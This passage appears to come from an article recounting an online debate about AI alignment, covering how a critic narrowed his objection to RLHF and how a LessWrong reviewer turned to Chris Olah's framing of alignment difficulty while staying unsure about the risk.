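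Clarifying a different term did change part of the argument. Harms had aimed much of his criticism at RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. A commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog was using RLHF as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. Harms confirmed this with Bentham's Bulldog and conceded that his own criticism had been too narrow, but he still thought that existing models weren't aligned.

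The LessWrong reviewer didn't defend the comparison with earlier technologies after the commenter called it an analogy. The reviewer's reply instead favored an approach they credited to the AI researcher Chris Olah, which spreads probability over different levels of difficulty for the alignment problem and looks for methods that would work at more and more of those levels. This expresses uncertainty more clearly than a comparison with the internet does. But the reviewer was "still not sure what the conclusion should be" about the danger.
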